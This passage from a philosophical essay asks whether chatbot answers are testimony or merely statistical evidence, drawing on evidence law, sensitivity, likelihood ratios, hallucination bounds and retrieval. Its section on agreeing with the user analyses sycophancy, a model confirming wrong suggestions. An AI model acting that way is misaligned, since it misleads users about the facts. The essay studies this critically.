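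It is harder to say who vouches for a commercial chatbot. Its developers usually warn that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, which comes close to refusing to vouch for any particular answer. Sparrow and Flenady also think it may be unjust to hold people responsible for answers they had no means of checking. Freiman adds that many people contribute to each output, so it may be impossible to say who is to blame when one is false.

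The case is simpler when someone passes on a model's text. A person who posts a chatbot's paragraph under their own name invites readers to ask what they meant by it and to think less of them if it is false. If they haven't checked it, they mislead readers about whether anyone has. This would be true even if models turned out to have minds, because the paragraph still wouldn't be the poster's testimony.

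How much value a text loses when no one stands behind it depends on the kind of text. If a post gives two factors of a very large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, so it doesn't matter what found them. A first-hand account of surviving a flood loses nearly all its value if it doesn't come from a survivor. The date of a battle falls in between. It is not anyone's personal recollection, but a reader who has to look it up is no longer relying on the post.

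### A new category, or the old ones?

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that models do not give testimony in the ordinary sense. Philosophers usually expect a testifier to intend to tell people things, to be answerable for them, and to be someone whom others can trust and who can betray that trust. Models fail on all three counts. But beliefs based on instruments are a poor fit too, because thermometers do not produce sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions:

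- the output states a claim, or someone can infer a claim from it;
- an AI generates the claim and an algorithm delivers it, with no human directly involved;
- receiving it is like receiving testimony from a person.

A recorded railway announcement is not a case of words that no one stands behind, because a person composed it in advance. A text message from a brother that a phone reads aloud is not one either, because it is the brother's testimony.

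These conditions identify the kind of output well enough, but they don't determine when to believe it. Under Freiman's full definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if all three conditions hold and the claim is true. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it would count a lucky guess as a source of knowledge. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, one of them could have been right by chance. The definition needs at least a reliability requirement.

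Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts more generally that new categories help. He suggests treating a language model as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use one system to model another, and checking which similarities matter for the question. Someone who wants to know whether to defer to a medical chatbot can then start from what philosophers already say about deferring to doctors.

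On Iizuka's view, users who take an answer at face value are treating the model as a testifier, and those who interpret or correct it are treating it as an instrument. An instrument can be informative even when its readings are wrong, as long as they are wrong in a stable way. Someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late can see that it shows 1:55 and learn that it is about 1:45. People can treat speakers similarly. If a man sees all colours reversed and says that the sky is yellow, a researcher who has studied him can learn that it is blue. Iizuka's own example is translation. ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for technical terms in philosophy such as "reliabilism", but he noticed patterns in the mistakes and could put in the right word himself.

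This works only when the errors have a pattern. A user who knows that a model's training ended in January can discount its answer about who the current mayor is. But nobody could work out Kalai's birthday from DeepSeek's three wrong dates, just as nobody could tell the time from a clock that is five minutes slow at one moment and four hours fast the next.

The philosopher Ted Mark offered another description in an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). Mark thinks that a model can at least in principle produce reliable indirect reports, in the way that a secretary might report what the director would say about something. A user is justified in believing a claim on the basis of the model's output if

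1. some speaker is an authority on the subject;
2. there is an utterance in which this speaker asserts the claim;
3. the model reliably reports the content of that assertion;
4. the user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

This account separates good answers from bad ones better than a new label does. Geographers have written that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so there is an assertion to report. When a model invents a birthday, there is no assertion to report, so the second condition fails even if the date happens to be right. The account also fits retrieval, where the user can often open the page and see who asserted what.

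It fits other uses less well. A model that answers from its training usually does not identify the speaker, so it is unclear whose assertion the user should take it to be reporting. And a reply about what a speaker *would* say need not match anything anyone has said. If a user asks for the sum of two long numbers that nobody has added, or describes a new combination of symptoms, no expert has stated the answer. Either the second condition is too strict or such answers need a different justification.

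Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have minds and perform full speech acts. Peter Graham examined their case at the UC Irvine conference. If Cappelen and Dever are right, models might testify in the ordinary sense, but users would still have to ask how reliable a model is, as they would with a person.

### Machines as witnesses

Courts have long relied on machines and have had to decide whether to treat their output as someone's testimony. The issue usually arises under the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof of what it states. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the person who made the statement was not under oath and the other side cannot cross-examine them.

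In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. An agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest, and prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at those coordinates, north of the border. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, because only a person can make a statement under the hearsay rule. It would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand. The judges accepted that machines can malfunction, but thought that courts should address this through the rules on authentication, which let a party show that a process produces accurate results.

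The hearsay rule in English criminal law also covers only statements made by people. But under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's representation depends on information that a person supplied, the court may admit it only on proof that the information was accurate. This requirement is easy to apply to a till, where one cashier types in the prices, but harder to apply to a language model, whose answer may depend on thousands of texts by people whom nobody could identify.

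In *Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted*, Zhou (2025) considers chatbot opinions under the same Act. The prevailing argument for excluding them is that nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. Zhou thinks the deeper problem is that a chatbot cannot have a moral motivation, so a judge could not justifiably believe its statement as testimony.

A lawyer could ask a chatbot why it gave a certain answer, but this may not amount to cross-examination, because the explanation would be more generated text and need not describe how the earlier answer came about. Lawyers may learn more by testing the model as they would test a machine. They can repeat the question, change irrelevant details, look up the sources and find out how often the model is right on similar questions.

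American rule-makers have tried to build such tests into the law. Experts who testify in federal courts must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts of the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a Rule 707 that would apply the same standard to machine output offered without an expert. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) objected that AI outputs are not testimony and do not express a human opinion. That may be true, but a court can judge whether a method is reliable without deciding whether its output is an opinion.

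Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without a human expert. The legal scholar Andrea Roth replied that courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Wilbur (2026) reported in November, in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, that Ontario has been drafting its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

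### Does somebody have to answer for it?

None of this law implies that a machine's output is merely statistical evidence. The eyewitness answers for her report, but that does not explain why it is better evidence than the market share. If it did, we should expect evidence that nobody answers for to be as weak as the market share, and evidence that somebody answers for to be stronger, but neither is true.

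Statistical evidence also needs a witness in court. Somebody has to testify that 90% of the buses belong to the Blue Bus Company, perhaps an official from the licensing office, who is under oath and open to cross-examination just as the eyewitness is. The mathematics instructor in the *Collins* case was a witness too. The official takes full responsibility for the percentage, yet the evidence about this particular bus is as statistical as before. The official arguably vouches only for the percentage, while the eyewitness vouches for whose bus it was. But if the official also swore that the bus was blue, purely because most buses are, the evidence would be no stronger. The eyewitness's word is stronger evidence only if it rests on something better than the official's, such as having seen the bus.

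Accountability also can't explain the difference by making the eyewitness more careful. The threat of prison may well make her more careful, but in Enoch and colleagues' comparison she is only as reliable as the market-share evidence even with that threat. Accountability still provides someone to question, blame and perhaps sue. These are good reasons for a court to prefer witnesses, and for a hospital to insist that a doctor sign off on a chatbot's diagnosis, but they are practical ones.

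Instruments show that evidence can bear on a particular case even when nobody is accountable for it. An office thermometer may have no intentions or beliefs, and its manufacturer may have gone out of business. But if it works, someone who reads 26°C on it learns how warm that office is today, not just how warm offices tend to be, because the room's temperature causes the reading. Mock jurors seem to recognize this, since they believed a computer program about the blue bus as readily as a human witness, although the program could not be punished for a false report.

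This removes one reason for treating a model's answer as a bare statistic, but an answer isn't like a thermometer reading just because a machine produced it. Suppose an office is at 25°C on 95% of days, and somebody hangs up a dummy thermometer with "25°C" painted on it. The dummy is right as often as a real thermometer that is wrong one day in twenty. But staff who look at the dummy learn nothing about today's temperature that they couldn't have inferred from the usual one. Nobody answers for either device, but only the real one would have shown a different temperature if the heating had failed.

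## Is a model's answer merely statistical evidence?

The real thermometer and the dummy are right equally often, so someone who knew only their success rates could not tell which one measures the temperature. Users of language models are often in a similar position. They may know that a model gets 95% of questions right but not how it arrived at the answer in front of them.

### Track record and content

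Suppose a user asks for the year of a minor medieval battle and the model answers "1361". The user could argue from the model's track record that 95% of its answers are true, so this one probably is too. This argument would work just as well if the model had answered "1316". It has the same form as the market-share case against the Blue Bus Company. The user could also argue from the content of the answer. The model gave 1361 out of all the years it could have given, and a likely explanation is that the battle took place in 1361 and somebody wrote this down.

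We can describe an eyewitness in both ways too. A juror might believe that the bus was blue because this witness saw it, or because most identifications by witnesses like this one are correct. Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that calling eyewitnesses would be of little use if people could not generally recognise, remember and accurately report what they see. Likewise, an expert can present a fingerprint as the defendant's, or as a pattern that few other people would match.

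In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) grants that all evidence may ultimately be statistical, but thinks this would not remove the difference between statistical and individualized evidence. If things that are not red often look red to a witness, we should be less confident that the taxi he saw looked red because it was red. Statistics about his eyesight affect how much we trust his report, but the report is still about the colour of this taxi.

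Percentages also raise a difficulty because the same answer belongs to many groups. Suppose the model is right on 95% of all factual questions, 97% of history questions, 85% of questions about medieval history and 60% of questions about minor medieval battles. All four figures are correct, and all apply to the answer "1361". This is the reference class problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists among the challenges for probabilistic accounts of legal proof. According to *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, people can manipulate the statistics by choosing the group that suits them if no principle favours one grouping over another.

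Narrower groups usually fit the case better, but the developers may have tested only five questions about minor battles, which makes 60% a very rough estimate. The narrowest group contains only this answer, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* recommends statisticians' methods for choosing between models, which typically weigh a better fit against added complexity. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe another proposal, by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman. He thinks a source needs to be reliable only across cases similar to the actual one, as long as the range is wide enough that a correct output is no accident. For "1361", the similar cases might be questions about other little-known battles. His proposal seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide which cases count as similar.

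### Equal accuracy, different evidence

Even when everyone agrees on the group, accuracy can hide whether a source responds to the individual case at all. Vandenburgh mentions a disease that 2% of patients have. A predictor that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time without examining anybody. Compare it with a test that detects 95% of the ill patients and clears 98% of the healthy ones. For 10,000 patients, the results would be:

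| | Always "healthy" | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients cleared | 9,800 of 9,800 | 9,604 of 9,800 |
| Ill patients detected | 0 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of "healthy" | 1 | 19.6 |

The likelihood ratio in the last row measures how much a report of "healthy" tells us about the patient who receives it:

likelihood ratio = P("healthy" | the patient is healthy) / P("healthy" | the patient is ill)

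The likelihood ratio is 1/1 = 1 for the constant predictor, which never examines anyone, and 0.98/0.05 = 19.6 for the real test. Before any report, the odds that a given patient is healthy are 49 to 1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the report. The constant predictor leaves them at 49 to 1, while the real test raises them to about 960 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

The real test also gives a result of "ill" for 386 patients, only 190 of whom are ill, so that result is wrong slightly more often than right. Yet it raises the patient's chance of being ill from 2% to 49%, which makes it strong evidence about that patient. How often a source is right therefore doesn't measure how much evidence it gives about a particular case, and a source that is right 98% of the time may give none.

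Someone who did not know how rare the disease is could learn this from the constant predictor's record and then be confident that a given patient is healthy. But reading that patient's report would add nothing to this confidence, as with the dummy thermometer.

A language model cannot reach high accuracy in this way on questions that have many possible answers. If it answered "1361" to every question about the date of a battle, it would nearly always be wrong. The danger is greater when most questions of one kind have the same answer. Most moles are harmless, for example, so a model that answered "harmless" to every question about a mole would usually be right.

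### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh argues that the outputs of some machine-learning systems resemble the evidence in the Blue Bus case. One reason is that background frequencies can make a system accurate almost regardless of what it does, as with the rare disease. Another is that developers usually train systems to be accurate, which a system can achieve by relying on features unrelated to the question. His main example is the detection of Covid-19 in chest X-rays.

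In 2020 several research groups reported systems that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what such systems were detecting. The images without Covid came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with Covid came from an online collection that drew on scientific papers and websites. The models did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

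The models had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. Radiographers put a marker on each X-ray to distinguish left from right, and the marker styles differed between the two collections. When the researchers swapped the markers, the models' predictions shifted accordingly. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of Covid.

Unlike the constant predictor, these models responded to the individual image. On images from the original sources, a report of "Covid" must have had a high likelihood ratio, because the models gave it much more often for patients who had the disease than for patients who did not. But this was largely because the researchers had collected the Covid and non-Covid images in different places. A high likelihood ratio is therefore not enough to show that a report depends on the right thing.

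The case does not show that accurate systems usually work like this. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models could also learn genuine signs of Covid in the lungs, though they attribute only a minority of the models' performance to these. Vandenburgh concedes that training for accuracy can lead a system to the right features.

Using statistics also doesn't make a program's output merely statistical evidence. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) compares two programs that American courts have relied on. COMPAS estimates how likely a convict is to reoffend from what is generally true of people with a similar record and background. TrueAllele estimates how likely DNA from a crime scene is to have come from the defendant. Both programs output probabilities, but Schmidt and colleagues class the COMPAS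 score as merely statistical and think a DNA match can sometimes be individual evidence. A natural explanation is that COMPAS compares the convict with other people, while TrueAllele analyses something the culprit may have left behind.

### Thomson's causal link

Thomson had already proposed that individual evidence has a causal connection with the fact it supports. In her version of the bus case, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road, and Red Cab operated six out of ten taxis in town that night. This makes it 60% probable that the taxi was one of Red Cab's, but the company's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would have the right connection:

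- A witness says that the taxi looked red. Its being red would explain why it looked red to him.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening which turned into a drunken brawl. This would explain why one of its taxis caused an accident.
- Soon after the accident, a driver who seems drunk crashes a red taxi four blocks further on. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Evidence can have this connection to one part of a claim and not another. Mrs Smith could see that a taxi was coming towards her but couldn't see its colour. Her testimony is therefore individual evidence that a taxi forced her off the road, but not that the taxi was red.

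Statistics can have the right connection too. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant, who then shows that the racial composition of the employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population. The difference is evidence that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the make-up of the workforce and the applicant's rejection.

Thomson thinks the connection matters because a correct verdict without it is just luck. She compares two people who correctly predict that someone will lose a lottery. Alfred knows only that Bert has five of the hundred tickets. Alice knows that the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket, and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. Alice's reason guarantees that Bertha will lose, but Alfred's would not guarantee that Bert will lose, however many tickets there were.

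Chiao objects that the statistics in the standard examples are often causally connected to what the defendant did. If Jones was one of 99 prisoners out of 100 who attacked a guard, his joining in helped to make the number 99 rather than 98. But in the taxi case Thomson also requires something that distinguishes Red Cab's taxis from the others, such as their colour, to help produce the evidence. The number 99 does not depend on anything that distinguishes Jones from the prisoner who refused.

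Schmidt and colleagues raise another objection, which is harder to meet. If the taxi was green and the witness was mistaken, its being red cannot have caused his report, so jurors would have to know the taxi's colour before they could tell what kind of evidence they had. The best reply is probably that jurors can be more or less confident that the colour caused the report. A chatbot's users are in the same position. The wording of an answer does not show what caused it, but users can have good reason to expect a causal connection to the facts on some questions and not on others.

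### From the fact to the answer

Chiao doubts that language models have the right causal connection with the facts. He says a model completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely continuation in its training data. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models track patterns in text rather than what makes statements true. On their view, a model's outputs are accurate only when its probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains it. They think that adding retrieval makes a model more convincing without giving it knowledge.

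But the probabilities favour Armstrong because he walked on the Moon. People saw it on television and wrote about it, other writers repeated what they had read, and training on these texts made his name the most likely continuation. His walk is one of the causes of the model's answer, just as it is for a pupil who learned the answer from a textbook. Although the model predicts text, its answers can still depend on the events that the text describes.

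Question A, about the capital of Australia, works in the same way. Because Canberra is the capital, mapmakers, journalists and officials describe it that way, and their texts shape the model. The fact therefore helps explain why the model answers "Canberra", just as the taxi's colour helps explain why a witness says that it looked red. This link between fact and answer can break if many people write something false. For example, because many texts repeat the popular claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model might repeat it too, although nobody could see the wall from there.

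A track record can be evidence that such a chain exists. If a model correctly names nearly all the world's capitals, neither luck nor giving the same answer every time can explain its success, so the record is evidence of a cause, as the employer's figures are. The constant predictor's 98% accuracy is not, because the rarity of the disease fully explains it.

Silva (2023), in *Merely statistical evidence*, gives another example in which the process behind a statistic matters. A lottery machine throws out odd-numbered tickets before the draw, but very occasionally misreads one. Silva thinks that someone with an odd-numbered ticket is entitled to believe it has lost, although their evidence is merely statistical, but that someone with a ticket in an ordinary lottery is not. The machine is supposed to make odd-numbered tickets lose, and the statistics reflect how well it does this. Developers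 who train a model to answer truthfully could perhaps argue that its record similarly reflects how well it does what they trained it to do. The argument would be weaker for a base model, which they train only to predict text.

Question B, about an obscure person's birthday, is different. If the birthday was not in the training data, it cannot have influenced the model through that data. The model produces a date because the question calls for one, but nothing connects that date with the person's actual birthday. If an obituary in the training data gave the birthday once, there could be a connection, although models often fail to produce rare facts that they have stored.

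A single answer can be connected with some facts and not with others. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT gave *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning*, from the same university in 2002. The title and year are wrong, but the university and field are right, probably because texts about Kalai influenced those parts of the answer. Similarly, Mrs Smith's testimony is good evidence that she met a taxi but no evidence of its colour.

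In mathematics a connection need not be causal, since, as Thomson notes, one statement can guarantee another by entailing it. A model can therefore get a sum right by working it out, even if the sum appears in no text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave the answer as either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one, so its answer depended on the letters.

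### The theorem about facts seen only once

The rough bound that links a base model's hallucinations to facts seen only once has an exact form, which Kalai and colleagues proved for arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of *N* examples, each pairing a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

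error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*.

If the singleton rate is 20%, there are 100 million examples and δ is zero, the base model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million examples, that minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about *s*, so for large collections the lower bound could not be much higher.

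The facts a model has seen once matter mainly because, as in Turing's method, their number helps us estimate how many facts are missing from its data. The model does not necessarily get these facts wrong. But a calibrated base model will give dates for people who do not appear in its data about as often as real texts do, and almost all of those dates will be wrong.

The proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose we use the model to sort statements into true and false by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Half of the test statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate on this test. For birthdays that were not in its training data, the model sorts little better than a coin toss, so nearly all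 the dates it generates will be false.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the data contain. These assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors without them. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, however, and a model can avoid errors by being less calibrated. Later training can have this effect on calibration. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

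In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, and this reduced hallucination. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from an accurate database and output "I don't know" for all others would never hallucinate.

### Which answers resemble a market share?

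The answer "Canberra" is more like an eyewitness's report than a market-share figure, because the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital helped to produce it. The same is true of an answer that a model has correctly taken from a reliable web page.

An invented birthday is more like the word of a witness who saw nothing and made something up than like a market share. The Blue Bus Company's market share makes it 90% probable that the bus was blue, but an invented birthday has only about one chance in 365 of being right. If a model draws 95% of its answers from the facts and invents the rest, its user is in a similar position to a juror who knows that one witness in twenty makes things up.

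This comparison does not show that the user may believe the answer. Vandenburgh thinks we should not trust a person who tells us what they know 90% of the time and deliberately invents facts the other 10%. If he is right, an answer can come from the facts even though the user should not simply accept it.

A model's answer is most like the market share when the model gives it because it is usually true of similar cases. Suppose a user asks for the mother tongue of a little-known Brazilian footballer, and no text in the training data mentions it. The model answers "Portuguese", which is very probably right. But the answer comes from what most Brazilians speak, and nothing about this player's childhood affected it. It is like the official's sworn statement that the bus was blue, made only because most buses are.

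Question C, about an office that may have changed hands, combines the two. When a model trained on old texts names Anne Hidalgo as the mayor of Paris, its answer is connected with the fact that she was mayor when people wrote those texts. But the user has only a statistic to support the claim that she is still mayor, namely how rarely mayors leave office in any given month.

Users cannot always tell these cases apart by reading the answer. If the footballer had once told an interviewer that he grew up speaking Portuguese, and the model had learned it from the interview, the answer would still be "Portuguese".

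## Would the model have said the same if it were false?

Some Brazilians grow up speaking German. If the footballer had been one of them, he would have said so in the interview, and a model that had learned his mother tongue from it would probably have answered "German". A model that had learned only what most Brazilians speak would still have answered "Portuguese". Enoch and colleagues think this kind of difference explains much of our suspicion of statistical evidence.

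### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. The idea is best known from Robert Nozick, who made it a requirement for knowledge in 1981, along with adherence, the condition that the person would believe the claim if it were true. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace earlier versions of sensitivity to Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman in the 1970s. Enoch and colleagues claim only that, other things being equal, a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, without insisting that knowledge requires sensitivity.

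To apply the test to the bus case, suppose that the bus had been red and everything else had been as close as possible to how it was. The Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on its market share would still have found it liable. But the eyewitness would probably have seen a red bus and said so, and a court that relied on her testimony would not have found the company liable. So only the verdict based on her testimony is sensitive.

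This assumes that she can tell the buses apart, which does not follow from her being right 70% of the time. If 70% of the buses are blue, a witness who calls every bus blue is right 70% of the time, but she would have said "blue" even if the bus had been red. If instead half the buses are blue and she identifies 70% of each colour correctly, she is still right 70% of the time when she says "blue". But if the bus had been red, there would have been only a 30% chance of her calling it blue.

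The definition includes "most probably" because an unlikely situation can still be a near one. In the lottery case, the newspaper might have misprinted the numbers on the day your ticket won, and that situation may be as near as one in which it printed them correctly. Your belief still counts as sensitive, because the newspaper would most probably have got the numbers right.

Sensitivity also helps explain why courts are more willing to accept DNA matches, although these involve statistics too. If the defendant had not committed the crime, the police would very probably not have found his DNA at the scene.

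### Should courts care?

This does not mean that courts should reject insensitive evidence. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose the criminal justice system their children will live under. Courts in System A meet some philosophical standard, such as convicting only on sensitive evidence. Courts in System B do not, but they are less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues think choosing System A would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that their epistemic account was never meant to justify conclusions about the law of evidence.

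The choice is harder if accuracy just means the share of correct results. A predictor that calls every patient healthy can be slightly more accurate than a real test for a rare disease, yet no parent would choose it, because it misses every sick child. Enoch and colleagues can reply that a measure of accuracy should weight each kind of error by the harm it does. The real test then scores higher on its results, without any appeal to sensitivity.

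Their own defence of the courts is about incentives, and they adapt it from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Someone deciding whether to break the law today cannot change his existing character, so the more a court relies on character evidence, the less he gains by behaving well.

Now imagine John at the gates of a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. The law deters him only so far as gatecrashing raises the fine he can expect:

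deterrent = fine × [P(fined | he gatecrashes) − P(fined | he pays)]

Suppose the fine is £100 and a ticket costs £30. If the court relies on a camera that catches 70% of gatecrashers and wrongly picks out 10% of people who paid, gatecrashing raises John's expected fine by £60, so he does better to buy a ticket. But if the court fines people because 98% of the crowd are gatecrashing, it will fine John whether or not he pays, so he has no reason to buy a ticket. He also has no reason to buy one if hardly anyone else is gatecrashing, because a court relying on the statistics will then clear him either way.

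At the gates, John wants to know whether the court will punish him if he buys a ticket. If he gatecrashes, we can ask at his trial whether the court would have punished him had he bought one. We ask the same question to find out whether the verdict is sensitive. Enoch and colleagues conclude that one counterfactual explains both why the statistics seem a poor basis for belief and why courts have a practical reason to distrust them.

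The two explanations can lead to different conclusions. For some crimes, if the defendant decided against the crime, it would not happen at all, so statistics could not be used to convict him of it. A bus company's incentives differ because it decides how long its drivers work rather than whether to cause a particular accident. Enoch and Fisher suggest that whether courts admit statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

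Incentives do not matter to a chatbot user who only wants the date of a battle, but the user can still ask whether the answer would have been different if the battle had happened on another date.

### Canberra, a birthday and a mayor

If Australia's politicians had chosen another site for their capital more than a century ago, mapmakers and journalists would have named that city instead, and so would the model. The user's belief on question A is therefore sensitive. The model would still have answered "Canberra" if the government had moved the capital last month, after the model's training ended. But such a sudden move seems a more distant possibility than a different original choice, because moving a capital takes years of planning, which people would have written about.

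Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that the probability a model gives to a statement reflects how often similar statements appear in its training text, not whether the statement is true. That frequency depends on the fact in Canberra's case, but not for every claim. People credit Winston Churchill with so many witty remarks that they might well have credited him with a particular one even if somebody else had made it. Even if the model is right to attribute the remark to Churchill and nearly every text agrees, the user's belief is insensitive.

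On question B, an invented birthday is nearly always wrong, and a false belief cannot be sensitive. A lucky guess is harder to assess. Suppose a model picks a date at random, answers "3 October" and happens to be right. The person's birth had no effect on the model's choice, so it is more natural to hold that choice fixed when we imagine the person born on another day. The model would then still have answered "3 October", and the user's belief fails the test. If we instead imagine the model picking again, it would probably have given a different date, so the belief passes, which seems the wrong result. Even then, the belief fails Nozick's adherence condition, since the model would probably not give the correct date again.

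The likelihood ratio avoids the difficulty. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of answering "3 October" whether or not that is the right date, so the ratio is 1 and the answer is no evidence for that date. The ratio for the market share is also 1, because the share would have been the same whichever company's bus caused the accident.

For question C, suppose somebody asked a model on 1 March 2026 who the mayor of Paris was. The model's training data ended in January, and it answered "Anne Hidalgo" without searching. This was correct, since she did not leave office until 28 March. But the model would have given the same answer if she had resigned in February, so a belief based on that answer was insensitive even though it was true.

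Reynolds (2026) explains the general problem in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. A trained model can benefit from corrections that people made before its training, such as editors' fixes to an encyclopedia. After training, a new change in the world can't affect the model's output unless something else connects the two. Asking again does not help, even with ten copies of the model. They would all name Hidalgo, and their agreement would show only that they had learned from the same old texts.

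### When retrieval repairs an outdated answer

Retrieval can make the model's answer depend on the current facts, but only if several steps succeed. If Hidalgo had resigned in February, somebody would have had to update a page, and the model would have had to search, find that page rather than an older one, and follow it instead of what it learned in training. If any of these steps would have failed, the model would have given the same answer, so a user's belief in that answer is insensitive even though the model can search.

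Phukan and colleagues' test comes close to observing this counterfactual, because the people in it had died or left office since the models' training ended. Models with their provider's own search tool usually reported the change when asked directly about a post, so their answers to such questions mostly depended on who held it. They missed more changes when the request did not mention them, and a user who makes such a request may not notice that the answer depends on who is still in office.

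Giving a model new information can also change one part of its behaviour but not another. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a new date, the models named the new year but didn't change their verb tenses to match. A user who checked only the year would have thought that the new date had taken full effect.

Experimenters can test the last step by giving a model a document that contradicts what it learned. Like DeGrave and colleagues' swapping of the markers on X-rays, this shows which input the output depends on, but not whether the output depends on the facts. If a document names Sydney as Australia's capital and the model repeats this, the answer depends on the document, which is wrong. A model that ignored the document would do better on this question, but if it also ignored a report of last week's election, it would get question C wrong.

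So neither following documents nor resisting them makes a model's answers sensitive in general. A good test would include false documents about settled facts and true documents about recent changes, and check whether the model treats them differently. Even a model that does is limited by its sources. For example, if a city's website is out of date, a model that reads it correctly will still name the previous mayor.

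### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also depend on the user instead of the facts. Sharpton and colleagues describe this tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. It matters most when the user suggests an answer, as in "The battle was in 1361, wasn't it?"

Suppose a model confirms 98% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. If the suggested date had been wrong, the model would probably have confirmed it anyway, so a user who believes it on the model's word has an insensitive belief. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6. For a user who was undecided, the model's "yes" raises the probability that the date is 1361 only from 50% to 62%. The same model might be right 95% of the time when users ask for the date without suggesting one, but we can infer little from that about its confirmations.

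Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, describe a judge or juror who is dogmatic about a defendant's guilt. Something is wrong with a person who would have convicted the defendant regardless, even if he is guilty and could not easily have been innocent. A chatbot that confirmed every suggestion would have the same fault, even when the suggestion was true.

Sensitivity does not always reveal this fault. Suppose the user had read "1361" on a plaque at the battlefield. If the battle had been in 1362, the plaque would have given that date, the user would have suggested it and the model would have confirmed it. The user's belief is therefore sensitive, but only because of the plaque, and the model added nothing. To judge the model's contribution, we have to keep the user's suggestion the same and change only the date of the battle.

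### Grudges and opportunists

Smith objects that whether evidence is sensitive can depend on facts that the court never hears. Suppose the eyewitness did see a blue bus, but would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she had seen, because of a private grudge. Her testimony is true but insensitive. If nobody in court knows about the grudge, it still seems acceptable to rely on her.

The same is true if the bus was red and she lied. Blome-Tillmann points out in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* that a false verdict can never be sensitive. If only a sensitive verdict could meet the standard of proof, a court that convicted an innocent person would always be at fault, however strong the misleading evidence was. But courts clearly do sometimes convict innocent people without being at fault.

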